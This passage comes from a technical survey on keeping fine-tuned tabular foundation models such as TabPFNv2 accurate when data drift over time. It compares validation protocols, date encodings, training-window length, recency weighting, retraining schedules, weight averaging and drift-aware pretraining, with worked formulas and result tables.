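The two largest tables had the largest improvements, as expected if the number of rows matters. Error fell by more on temperatures than on the California table, where it fell by 4%, even though the temperature test data come from later dates. So later test data don't always mean a small gain. A shortage of rows could explain a gain close to zero, but not the 9% increase in error on Moscow property prices, because the loan and travel-time samples were smaller and showed no such harm.

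In BeyondArena's regression, foundation models without fine-tuning did worse on very large tables. This differs from the size effect here, where fine-tuning seems to help less with only a few thousand rows, so evidence for one effect doesn't support the other.

### Many correlated or noisy columns

Many columns in industrial tables overlap with each other or have little to do with the label, which is a particular problem for models that look for similar rows. Suppose a model compares rows by squared distance, and p of the columns are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise alone typically makes two training rows' squared distances from the test row differ by about √(12p), which is about 11 for ten noisy columns and 110 for a thousand. A real difference of 30 between a good and a bad match would usually be visible with ten noisy columns but not with a thousand.

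Correlated columns cause a different error. If a table has 50 versions of one measurement, an unweighted distance counts that measurement 50 times. Fine-tuning could correct both problems by learning which columns to ignore, but with only a few thousand rows it might learn to ignore the wrong ones. Having more columns could therefore increase the gain from fine-tuning or eliminate it.

The evidence that width hurts is weaker for TabPFNv2 than for TabR. The travel-time subsamples are the widest and have the fewest rows, yet TabPFNv2 beat TabM on all five of them and on the insurance table, both with and without fine-tuning. It did worse than TabM on loan defaults and Moscow property prices, which have more rows per column than the travel-time table. So neither the number of columns nor the number of rows per column is enough to predict where TabPFNv2 will fail, and the content of the columns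 probably matters too.

One could test this by removing uninformative and duplicated columns while keeping the rows and dates the same. If the fine-tuning gain recovered on both random and time-ordered splits, the number of columns would be the cause. If it recovered only on the random split, some of the remaining columns might have changed meaning over time.

### The choice of rows

Subsampling can make results uneven. The TabReD version of the travel-time data has about 192,000 rows, but each fine-tuning run trained on 1,014 of them. A random sample this small covers the same dates as the full table but contains far fewer close matches for any given trip, and fewer recent ones.

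On Moscow property prices, TabPFNv2's error depended heavily on the choice of rows. Without fine-tuning, it ranged from 0.248 on one subsample to 0.324 on another, while the plain neural network's error stayed between 0.253 and 0.266. On the subsample where TabPFNv2 did best, it beat the plain network and was still slightly ahead after fine-tuning raised its error to 0.261.

Such differences between subsamples could still involve an effect of time. If a sample had few recent sales, a retrieval-based model would have to rely on older ones, and its errors would then depend on how much prices had changed. Rubachev and colleagues' results can't distinguish this from chance in sampling. A simple first check would be to compare the dates of the rows in the best and worst subsamples. A stronger check would be to draw new samples of the same size from only the oldest or only the newest part of the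 training period. If the age of the rows made no difference to the fine-tuning gain, the differences between subsamples would probably come from having too few rows.

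## What helps fine-tuned models hold up on later data?

Many methods might help a model cope with gradual change, but researchers have tested only a few on fine-tuned foundation models. There is good evidence that fine-tuning a language model on labels from the latest year works better than using the same number of labels from all past years. Averaging an image model's fine-tuned weights with its original ones improved accuracy on later satellite images. Researchers have tested methods for tabular data mostly on models trained from scratch, so the results may not apply to a fine-tuned TabPFNv2.

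| Method | Models in the main tests | Later test data? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the newest rows for training | Networks and trees trained from scratch | Yes | Less direct validation |
| Giving the model an encoded date | Networks trained from scratch | Yes | Very little |
| Fine-tuning on recent labels | Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | New labels every year |
| Giving recent data more weight | Small networks and linear models | Yes | Very little |
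| Training the prediction layer first | Fine-tuned image models | No | A short extra training stage |
| Averaging fine-tuned and original weights | Fine-tuned CLIP | Yes, for satellite images | Almost none |
| Averaging the predictions of several models | Fine-tuned TabPFNv2 and networks trained from scratch | Yes, for the networks | Several times the compute |
| Pretraining on tables that drift | TabPFN without fine-tuning | Yes | A new pretraining run |

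### Which data to use for validation

In TabReD, the validation rows come from just before the test period, so the model never trains on the past rows most like the test data. In the moving-threshold example, the correct threshold rises by 0.05 each period. If a developer with data from periods 1 to 8 sets aside periods 7 and 8 for validation, the latest period left for fitting is period 6. A threshold fitted to period 6 has an average error of 17.5% in periods 9 and 10, compared with 7.5% for one fitted to period 8.

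Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's later test sets and changed only how they divided the earlier rows between training and validation. Dividing those rows randomly improved the test scores of 11 methods by 2.17% on average.

The random division helped because it moved some of the newest rows into the training set. This doesn't justify a random *test* split, because the score on the randomly chosen validation rows would still be a poor estimate of future performance. Cai and Ye could tell that the random division was better only because they had a later test set.

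To find the cause, they varied one thing at a time for MLP-PLR, TabM and the retrieval-based ModernNCA. Moving the training data closer to the test period, while keeping the validation and test rows the same, improved scores by 1.62% on average. ModernNCA gained the most, at 2.19%, as one would expect of a model that relies on the labels of similar training rows. They then changed only the validation rows. Scores were 0.59% better when the time gap between training and validation data was closer to the gap between training and test data.

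Their recommended protocol follows from these results:

1. Train on the newest rows, right up to the start of the test period.
2. Validate on the oldest rows, chosen so that they are about as far in time from the training data as the test rows are.
3. Use the validation score to choose the settings and the stopping point.

Validating on data older than the training data assumes that data change about as much going backwards in time as going forwards. When Cai and Ye validated on older rows instead of newer ones, keeping the time gaps the same, scores fell by 0.91%, less than the 1.62% gained by training on newer rows. But the assumption can fail, as it did for malware detectors and language models that did better on data older than their training data than on newer data. In such cases, an older validation set would understate the drift, and fine-tuning might go on for too long.

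The table shows the improvement over TabReD's original division for seven of the methods.

| Method | Random division | Cai and Ye's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4.30% | 3.50% |
| ModernNCA | 2.53% | 2.49% |
| CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 2.09% | 2.37% |
| TabR | 2.00% | 2.20% |
| XGBoost | 1.79% | 2.06% |
| TabM | 1.51% | 1.25% |
| MLP-PLR | 0.73% | 0.75% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 2.17% | 2.18% |

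Cai and Ye prefer their protocol because its results vary less between runs. The standard deviation rose by an average of 17% with their protocol and 154% with the random division. But the 154% average comes largely from XGBoost (456%) and LightGBM (616%), whose scores hardly vary between runs in the first place. For the MLP, the random division raised the standard deviation by 2%, while their protocol raised it by 30%.

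BeyondArena's results seem to suggest the opposite. *Beyond IID* ran an ablation (a test that changes one part of a set-up at a time) comparing random validation splits with splits matched to the task, such as blocks of consecutive dates for time-ordered tables. Matched splits gave the better average rank in every comparison, although the order of the models stayed the same.

The two findings are compatible because BeyondArena still trains on its newest rows. For most tables, it divides the training data into eight blocks, trains eight versions of each conventional model with a different block left out, and averages their predictions. Seven of the eight versions therefore train on the newest block. Because little training data is lost either way, the comparison mostly shows the benefit of more realistic validation. But the ablation combines time-ordered and grouped tables, so the benefit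 for time-ordered tables alone could be smaller.

Neither study fine-tuned a foundation model, but someone fine-tuning TabPFNv2 could still apply both lessons. They could use recent validation rows to choose the number of training steps, then restart from the original weights and train for that many steps on all the rows. This roughly doubles the compute, which matters little when a run takes a few minutes, but it leaves no validation data to check the second run.

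### Giving the model the date

Many developers drop the date column, and Cai and Ye found that simply adding it back doesn't help. Entering the date as one number made scores 0.05% worse on average over three models, and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second made them 0.39% worse.

They got better results with pairs of waves. For a cycle of length T, such as a week or a year, the model receives

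sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

These numbers place the last hour of Sunday next to the first hour of Monday, which a plain day number doesn't. A small trainable layer combines the waves for daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, and the developer can add the standardised date to represent a trend.

This encoding improved scores by 0.54% on average, but the gain was 1.31% for the MLP, 0.30% for ModernNCA and only 0.01% for MLP-PLR. Cai and Ye suspect the encoding works poorly with the numerical embeddings in MLP-PLR. They also found that an MLP without the encoding learned to separate weekdays from weekends but lost the yearly cycle in the data. With the encoding, more of the original pattern reappeared in the network's internal representation.

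A user can add wave columns to a table for any tabular foundation model, with or without fine-tuning. BeyondArena does something similar, converting each date into ten numbers, some of them periodic. The foundation models in BeyondArena had some information about seasons, so their results on time-ordered tables don't show how they would do without it.

### How much of the past to use

A developer with ten years of labels has to decide how many of them to use. More examples reduce the error that comes from a limited sample, but the extra ones are older and may no longer apply. Let n be the number of most recent examples used, d the complexity of the model (roughly, how much it has to learn from the data), and D the most that the distribution moves from one example to the next. The oldest example then comes from a distribution at most about Dn away from the current one, and the error is of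 order

error(n) = √(d/n) + Dn

The sampling error √(d/n) falls as n grows, while the drift error Dn rises. Their sum is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−½ × √d × n^(−3/2) + D = 0

n = d^(1/3) × (2D)^(−2/3)

The best number of examples is therefore proportional to d^(1/3) × D^(−2/3). For example, if d is 100 and D is 0.000001, the best number is about 29,000.

| Examples used | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
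|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 29,000 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 200,000 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.222 |

If drift is eight times as fast, the best n falls to about 7,300, a quarter of its previous value, and the smallest possible error doubles. The formula omits constants that are unknown for real datasets, so it is only a guide to how the window should change and can't give its exact length.

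The best window in months also depends on how quickly examples arrive. If r examples arrive each month and the distribution moves by M each month, then D = M/r, and this window is proportional to r^(−1/3) × M^(−2/3). If a firm gets eight times as many examples a month as its rival and M is the same for both, it should use about half as many months of data, which still gives it about four times as many examples.

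Fine-tuning might also favour short windows, because a pretrained model has less left to learn than one trained from scratch, which is like having a smaller d. If pretraining reduced d to an eighth of its value, the best window would be half as long. This is only a conjecture, because d for a fine-tuned network isn't simply its number of weights. The formula also assumes the worst case, in which the data keep moving in one direction. When sales follow a yearly cycle, last December may be a better guide to this December than November is.

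*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on this trade-off. They trained ordinary models on all past periods, with and without the period number as an input, and on the last period alone. Eight of their 18 datasets were artificial and had stronger shifts on average; the other ten were real. The table gives the AUROC on later data.

| Model | Training data | Artificial datasets | Real datasets |
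|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | All periods | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| CatBoost | All periods, with period number | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| CatBoost | Last period only | 0.684 | 0.752 |
| LightGBM | All periods | 0.617 | 0.778 |
| LightGBM | All periods, with period number | 0.687 | 0.778 |
| LightGBM | Last period only | 0.662 | 0.706 |
| Neural network | All periods | 0.621 | 0.714 |
| Neural network | All periods, with period number | 0.650 | 0.719 |
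| Neural network | Last period only | 0.688 | 0.648 |

Where the shift was strong, using only the last period worked better than pooling all periods without dates. But on the real datasets, it lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07, which fits the formula because these datasets were small and a single period had few rows.

### Fine-tuning on the latest year

Thomas and colleagues tested how much recent labels help a fine-tuned language model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to read descriptions of software vulnerabilities and name the type of flaw. To simulate a fixed budget for expert labels, they drew the same number of training examples either from all years before the test year or from only the year just before it. They did this for test years from 2022 to 2025, with five budgets and five seeds.

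Fine-tuning on the latest year's labels gave higher average accuracy in all 20 combinations of year and budget, by a mean of 2.63 percentage points. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, measured on the next year's data, was also 2.63 points larger with recent labels. This is direct evidence that the age of the fine-tuning data matters, though it comes from one model and one task.

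Because the equal budget fixes n, the sampling error in the formula is the same for both versions, and older labels have only a disadvantage. The experiment therefore supports labelling recent cases first. It doesn't show that a firm should throw away old labels it has already paid for. Testing that would require comparing the latest year's labels with a larger set covering every year.

More recent data don't always give better results, even when the amounts are equal. Thomas and colleagues also continued pretraining small language models on unlabelled text from one year at a time, then tested them on the next year's text. The newest year was always best for medical abstracts, but in only 12 of 18 cases for scientific preprints. On the preprints, instead picking the version that did best on the current year's text reduced the average shortfall from the best choice by 87%.

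They found a similar difference when they pretrained models from scratch. Models trained on only the last five years of web text usually predicted the next year's web text and medical abstracts better than models trained on all years, but there was no clear difference on preprints. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling older text less often instead of discarding it.

### Giving recent data more weight

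A developer can also keep all the data and give recent periods more influence. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, train a model to minimise

β₁ × L₁ + β₂ × L₂ + … + β_K × L_K

L₁ is the average loss on the latest period, L₂ on the one before, and so on. The weights β are never negative and add up to 1. If the periods are the same size, equal weights are equivalent to pooling them. Setting β₁ = 1 uses only the latest period.

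They derive the best weights by treating drift as many small random changes in how common each kind of example is. Let W_t be the factor by which a kind of example is more or less common in period t than in a shared underlying distribution. For periods of equal size, the best weights for predicting period T + 1 minimise

E[(W_{T+1} − Σ β_k W_{T+1−k})²] + r × Σ β_k²

The expectation measures how badly the weighted past matches the next period. The sum of squared weights measures sampling noise, which grows when the model relies on only one or two periods. The number r is large when each period has few examples.

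Suppose there are two past periods, each W has a variance of 1, and the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring periods and 0.64 between periods two apart. The best weight for the latest period is then

β₁ = (0.36 + r) / (0.4 + 2r)

The latest period gets 90% of the weight with unlimited data, where r is 0, and 57% when r is 1. With very little data, the weights approach 50% each. Common rules are special cases of this calculation. Pooling is best when sampling noise dominates. When drift dominates, it may be best to put most of the weight on the latest period or to reduce the weight exponentially with age, depending on how the random changes are related over time.

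Jeong and colleagues tested weighting on the school portraits from Wild-Time. They used weighted data to train a new prediction model on the last hidden layer's outputs from networks that Yao and colleagues had trained on pre-1970 portraits. Accuracy on later portraits rose for ten of the 11 training methods and fell slightly for the other, from 76.4% to 76.2%. For ordinary training, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%.

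Part of this improvement may come from retraining the last step rather than from the weights. Separating the two would also require retraining the last step with equal weights, which isn't part of the main comparison. Some of the smaller gains could also be due to chance, since there are only three trained networks per method.

They fitted a linear model to predict the next day's volatility of 15 stock-market indices. Their weights gave significantly smaller errors than pooling all the past data or using only the last ten weeks, but did about as well as ordinary exponential weights. A developer might therefore start with exponential weights, which have only one number to tune, the time it takes an example's weight to halve.

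Weighting is easy to apply to fine-tuning, because the developer only multiplies each example's loss by its weight. But Jeong and colleagues trained their networks directly on the portraits, so they did not test a fine-tuned foundation model.

### When to retrain

Recent data help only if someone updates the model. Suppose the cost of using an ageing model starts at zero and grows by a dollars a month, and each update costs C dollars. With an update every τ months, the average monthly cost is

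aτ/2 + C/τ

which is lowest when τ = √(2C/a).

For example, suppose accuracy falls by half a point a month, each lost point costs a firm $2,000 a month, and an update costs $8,000, mostly for labels. Then a is $1,000, and the firm should update every four months. If labels cost four times as much, it should wait about eight months.

The formula assumes that every update fully restores the model's performance, but updates often can't do this because the newest labels aren't available yet. If labels arrive a year late, the model is always at least a year behind, and in this example the delay adds $12,000 a month however often the firm retrains. A fixed schedule can also miss sudden changes. On the Brazilian kidney registry, yearly retraining didn't protect the models when the registry changed how it collected data.

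Developers must also choose between restarting from the pretrained weights and continuing from the last fine-tuned version. Continuing needs less compute, but each update moves the weights further from the pretrained ones. On the school portraits, the networks that continued from year to year reached 81.9% on later data before any reweighting, compared with 80.9% for ordinary training on all years together. The scores varied by 1.2 and 3.5 points between runs, so this difference is only weak evidence for continuing.

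TabPFNv2 can be kept up to date with less compute, because its user can replace old rows in the input with new ones every week and fine-tune the weights only occasionally. Whether this removes most of the decay depends on how much of it comes from the old rows rather than the fine-tuned weights.

### Training the prediction layer first

Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy for distorted features, with two stages:

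1. Freeze the encoder and train only the prediction layer.
2. Starting from that layer, fine-tune all the weights.

In the earlier example with the feature x₁ + x₂, the first stage already fits every training row exactly. Fine-tuning then has no error left to reduce, so the feature doesn't change and the model stays correct on later rows.

Real encoders aren't perfect, so the second stage still changes them, but usually less than ordinary full fine-tuning does. Across Kumar and colleagues' image datasets, training the prediction layer first raised accuracy compared with full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar data and about 10 points on shifted data. The extra first stage takes little compute, because the encoder needs to process each training image only once.

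These tests used fine-tuned foundation models, but the shifts involved new places, species and image collections, not later dates. The method probably helps TabPFNv2 less, because that model's prediction layer already works before fine-tuning. It would help more if a developer replaced that layer, for instance to predict a kind of label the original model doesn't support.

### Averaging fine-tuned and original weights

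*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* introduced a method called WiSE-FT, which averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight in the original:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned

The averaged model is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the averaged CLIP model kept much of what it had learned from fine-tuning and performed better on shifted images. Averaging the weights of two neural networks is not mathematically guaranteed to work and can produce a useless model. It seems to work here because both sets of weights come from the same starting point.

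WiSE-FT improved accuracy by 2 to 23 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on six shifts, including the satellite images from later years. It adds no compute to fine-tuning or prediction, since the result is a single model of the usual size. The developer has to choose α, but 0.5 is a reasonable default, and other values can be tested on recent validation data.

Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights requires an original model that can already do the task, as CLIP and TabPFNv2 can. It would therefore be easy to test with TabPFNv2 on the Moscow property prices, where fine-tuning hurt performance. If the error rose steadily with α, the fine-tuned model's share of the average, the best choice would be not to fine-tune.

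Stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights from different points in a single training run, is a different method and has done less well on later data. In Helli and colleagues' tests on real tables without dates as an input, it had an AUROC of 0.721, against 0.714 for the same kind of network without averaging. With dates, the AUROC was 0.712 with averaging and 0.719 without. On the school portraits, Jeong and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.8% for the method before reweighting, about a point below ordinary training. Stochastic weight averaging doesn't bring in the weights of an earlier pretrained model, so it can't recover knowledge that fine-tuning removed.

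### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages predictions instead of weights. Ensembles helped fine-tuned TabPFNv2 on random splits, and they helped networks trained from scratch when tested on TabReD's later data, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit for fine-tuned models on later data too.

That benefit has a limit. If each model's squared error has a shared part b² and an independent part v that varies between runs, the average of five models has a squared error of

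b² + v/5

Adding models to an ensemble can make the variance term, which is v/5 for five models, as small as the developer likes, but it leaves the squared bias, b², unchanged. If all five models learned last year's house prices, their average will still be too low after prices rise. Ensembles therefore help most where results differ greatly between runs, as TabReD's often did on later data. Five models also take five times the compute to fine-tune and run, unless they share most of their weights, as TabM's do.

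### Pretraining on tables that drift

Helli and colleagues pretrained a version of TabPFN on artificial tables whose underlying processes change over time. In the original TabPFN's pretraining, these processes stayed fixed.

Each artificial table starts with a structural causal model, a network of variables in which each depends on its causes and random noise. The program picks some variables as columns and another as the label. It then varies the strength of a few causal links over time. A second random network determines these changes from the period number, so several links can shift together, smoothly or in cycles.

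For example, a link might have strengths of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in the first three periods. A model that assumes a fixed process would predict the next period using a strength within that range. A model trained on millions of drifting tables can learn that 1.6 is a likely next value. The changing links can alter the inputs, the label frequencies or the relation between inputs and labels, depending on which variables become columns and which becomes the label.

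Helli and colleagues pretrained the model on about 31 million artificial tables, then used it with in-context learning, without fine-tuning. The table compares its results on later data with the best rival result on each measure. Calibration error means expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| Datasets | Measure | Best rival | Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 |
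| Artificial | AUROC | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| Artificial | Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Real | Accuracy | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| Real | AUROC | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Real | Calibration error | 0.083 | 0.062 |

Across all 18 datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.786 to 0.832, but nearly all of this gain came from the artificial ones. On real data it rose by 0.002, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The gains in accuracy and calibration are more convincing. Helli and colleagues acknowledge that real data often change in more complicated ways than a few shifting links.

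The model was slightly worse than the ordinary TabPFN on data from the training period. On the real datasets, its in-period AUROC was 0.887, compared with 0.894 for TabPFN with dates. A developer who looked only at in-period scores would have rejected it. It also has the original TabPFN's limits on table size, so Helli and colleagues had to subsample some datasets.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), an outside test of Drift-Resilient TabPFN, found less benefit on a benchmark of tables whose inputs shift. On every dataset where the shift clearly harmed the standard TabPFN, it also harmed the drift-resilient version by the same statistical criterion. This counts against using the drift-resilient model as a general remedy for changing inputs, but the benchmark doesn't directly test gradual change over time, which Helli and colleagues designed the model to handle. The paper also proposes detecting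 harmful shifts instead of adapting to them, and concludes that detection was more dependable on its benchmark.

Later models have continued to use drifting pretraining data. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) describes a data generator that includes seasonal patterns and sudden or gradual changes in selected columns. It also creates columns that predict the label in the training rows but not in the test rows, which exposes the model to cues that stop working. In principle, such a model could be a better starting point for fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on one company's past data might undo what the model learned about change, so a developer would need to compare the original and fine-tuned versions on later data.

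### Adjusting columns over time

The meaning of a value can depend on its date. An income of $50,000 is one standard deviation above the mean if the mean is $40,000 and the standard deviation is $10,000. Ten years later, the mean may have risen to $50,000, and the same income is average. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, built a small network that learns such adjustments. For column i at time t, it replaces the value x_i with

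γ_i(t) × YJ(x_i; λ_i(t)) + β_i(t)

Here γ changes the scale and β moves all values up or down. YJ is the Yeo-Johnson transformation, which makes a lopsided distribution more or less symmetrical:

YJ(x; λ) = ((x + 1)^λ − 1)/λ, for x ≥ 0 and λ ≠ 0

A similar formula covers negative values. At λ = 1 the transformation leaves x unchanged, and smaller values of λ compress large positive values of x. The small network, trained together with the main model, computes γ, β and λ from the encoded date. For a future date it has to extrapolate, so it can still be wrong if incomes suddenly stop rising.

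Cai and Ye tested the method on TabReD's later test data, using the training and validation protocol from their earlier paper. TabM's average rank improved from 7.25 to 3.50, the best of the methods they compared, followed by CatBoost at 4.375. The adjusted TabM beat the plain version on seven of the eight tables, though often by very little. CatBoost still predicted loan defaults and temperatures better than the adjusted TabM.

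The plain MLP improved by 2.09% on average, but about two thirds of this came from Moscow property prices, where its error fell from 0.264 to 0.235. Simply adding the encoded date reduced the error on that table to 0.243. Fine-tuned TabPFNv2 failed most clearly on the same table, so the MLP's improvement suggests that date information might help it too.

Adjusting only the input columns improved the MLP by 1.83%, compared with 2.09% for adjusting its inner layers and output as well. A developer could put this input adjustment in front of a pretrained foundation model without redesigning the model. Cai and Ye tested it only on the MLP, MLP-PLR and TabM, all trained from scratch. With TabPFNv2, the developer would have to train the adjustment through the pretrained model, either with the model's weights frozen or during fine-tuning. The few thousand rows in the TabReD subsamples might be too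 few to learn three changing numbers for each of several hundred columns.
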